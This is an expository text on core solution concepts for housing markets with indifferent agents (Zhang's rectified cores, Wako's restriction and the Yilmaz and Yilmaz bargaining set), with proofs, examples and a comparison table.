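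One of Zhang's examples has an allocation that is in the rectified strong core but not in the rectified exclusion core. Agents 1 and 2 have swapped objects, so agent 1 holds agent 2's object $b$ and agent 2 holds agent 1's object $a$. Agents 3 and 4 have also swapped, so agent 4 holds agent 3's object $c$. Agent 1 would rather have $c$, and agent 3 would rather have $b$. Agent 2 likes all four objects equally, and $c$ is agent 4's favourite. Agents 1 and 3 can't redistribute $b$ under the rectified strong core, because neither of them owns it. Under the rectified exclusion core, they can block the allocation because agent 1 already holds $b$ and can pass it to agent 3, who can evict agent 4 from $c$ and give $c$ to agent 1. Agent 2 keeps $a$, and only agent 4, who was holding agent 3's object, loses.

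All allocations in both cores are Pareto efficient. The grand coalition owns everything, so it always meets the condition and can block any allocation if another would make someone better off and no one worse off.

Zhang uses a version of top trading cycles with provisional trades, much like the rules of Alcalde-Unzu and Molis, to prove that neither core is ever empty. A group leaves only when each member holds one of their favourites among the remaining objects and the group holds all of its members' other favourites.

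Suppose a coalition could block the outcome in the sense of the rectified strong core. Let $j$ be the first of its gaining members to hold a favourite among the objects still in the market. Until then, only indifferent members of the coalition have traded, and by the condition the coalition owns every object they accepted, so all the coalition's objects have stayed with its members. Since $j$ prefers the object it would get by blocking to everything still in the market, that object must already have left with another member. If $j$ takes it, the members who have left are one object short, so one of them must accept an object that stayed behind. But everything they liked as much as their own object left with them or earlier. That member would therefore be worse off, so the coalition cannot block. Zhang proves with a longer argument that the outcome is also in the rectified exclusion core.

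In the housing market, the five cores lie inside one another:

$$\text{strong}\subseteq\text{exclusion}\subseteq\text{rectified exclusion}\subseteq\text{rectified strong}\subseteq\text{weak}.$$

Each can be strictly smaller than the next, but the first four are equal whenever the strong core is nonempty. Zhang's cores can therefore differ from the strong core only when it is empty. In that case, they rest on the assumption that indifferent agents are very hard to recruit. For example, an agent who likes every object equally can join only the grand coalition.

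### Members who must keep the same object

In *Farsighted House Allocation* (2009), Klaus, Klijn and Walzl describe a simpler restriction that Jun Wako proposed in 1999. Indifferent members may join a blocking coalition only if they get exactly the same object as before, rather than a different one they like equally. Wako called this *antisymmetric weak domination* and showed that the allocations that cannot be blocked this way are exactly the competitive ones.

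Competitive allocations still can't be blocked, for the same reason that they are in the weak core. A coalition could block one only if the total price of its objects rose, which is impossible when prices are fixed. Indifferent members don't change this, because they keep the same objects at the same prices.

For the converse, we take any allocation that no coalition can block. We draw an arrow from each agent to the original owner of the object they hold, and to the original owners of any objects they prefer. If a cycle contained an arrow to the owner of a preferred object, the agents in it could block by trading along the arrows, since some would gain and the rest would keep what they have. No such cycle exists, so we can set prices such that the objects in each trading cycle share one price and any object an agent prefers costs more than the one they hold. The allocation is therefore competitive.

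Wako's restriction guarantees a nonempty core and connects it to market prices, but it gives up efficiency. In the market where the exclusion core is empty, only the two swaps are competitive. After agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 3 prefers $a$ to $c$, and agent 2 is indifferent between them. Agent 2 still refuses to trade $a$ for $c$ because $c$ is a different object. Klaus and colleagues point out that tenants may prefer their own room to an identical one because they don't like moving. That would explain why agent 2 might keep $b$, the object they own, but not why they would keep $a$, which they would have to move to anyway.

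### Objections and counter-objections

Another approach lets indifferent agents join any coalition but ignores a block if it would lead to another block that undoes it. *The Bargaining Set of an Exchange Economy with Discrete Resources* (Yilmaz and Yilmaz, 2017) adapts this idea from Aumann and Maschler. An allocation $x$ is in the paper's *bargaining set* if no coalition strongly blocks it and every weak block has a counter-objection. A counter-objection is a weak block of the new allocation by a coalition that includes at least one member of the first blocking coalition and gives its own members objects they like exactly as much as those they had in $x$.

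We also need to know how a block affects outsiders. Yilmaz and Yilmaz assume that outsiders who were trading in a cycle with a coalition member get their own objects back, and the other outsiders keep what they have.

In the market with an indifferent owner, agents 2 and 3 can weakly block the swap between agents 1 and 2. But agents 1 and 2 can then block the new swap by returning to their original one, so the original swap is in the bargaining set. The swap between agents 2 and 3 is in the bargaining set for the same reason. Agent 2's willingness to change partners therefore keeps both swaps in the bargaining set, even though it empties the strong core.

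The table lists the allocations that satisfy each concept in three markets where the strong core is empty. In all three markets, agents 1 and 3 rank agent 2's object $b$ first. The columns differ in how the agents rank the other objects.

| Concept | Agent 2 likes all objects equally; 1 and 3 like their own second best | Agent 2 likes $a$ and $c$ best; 1 and 3 like each other's second best | Shared-partner game: $a$ and $c$ are equally good for everyone |
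|---|---|---|---|
| Strong core | none | none | none |
| Exclusion core | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ | none | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ |
| Both rectified cores | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ | $(b,c,a)$, $(c,a,b)$ | both swaps and both three-way trades |
| Bargaining set | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ | $(b,c,a)$, $(c,a,b)$ | both swaps and both three-way trades |
| Core with Wako's restriction | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$, no trade | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$ |
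| Weak core | $(b,a,c)$, $(a,c,b)$, no trade | both swaps and both three-way trades | both swaps and both three-way trades |

The bargaining set agrees with Zhang's cores in these small markets, and like them it is always nonempty and Pareto efficient. In their 2017 draft, Yilmaz and Yilmaz stated that it consists of exactly the outcomes of the versions of top trading cycles designed for ties. The published version, *Stability of an allocation of objects* (Yilmaz and Yılmaz, 2022), proves that it contains all these outcomes but may contain others.

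Zhang shows that this set can be larger than the strong core even when the strong core is nonempty. In a five-agent example, agent 2 keeps $b$ but likes $a$ just as much, while the other four trade in a cycle. Agent 1 wants $b$ most, so agents 1 and 2 can weakly block by swapping, which leaves agents 3, 4 and 5 with their own objects. Agents 4 and 5 then swap, and each gets an object as good as the one they had before the block. This counts as a counter-objection only if a member of the original coalition takes part, so agent 2 joins them and takes $b$ back from agent 1. Agents 4 and 5 don't need agent 2 for their swap, and agent 2 gains nothing by leaving agent 1.
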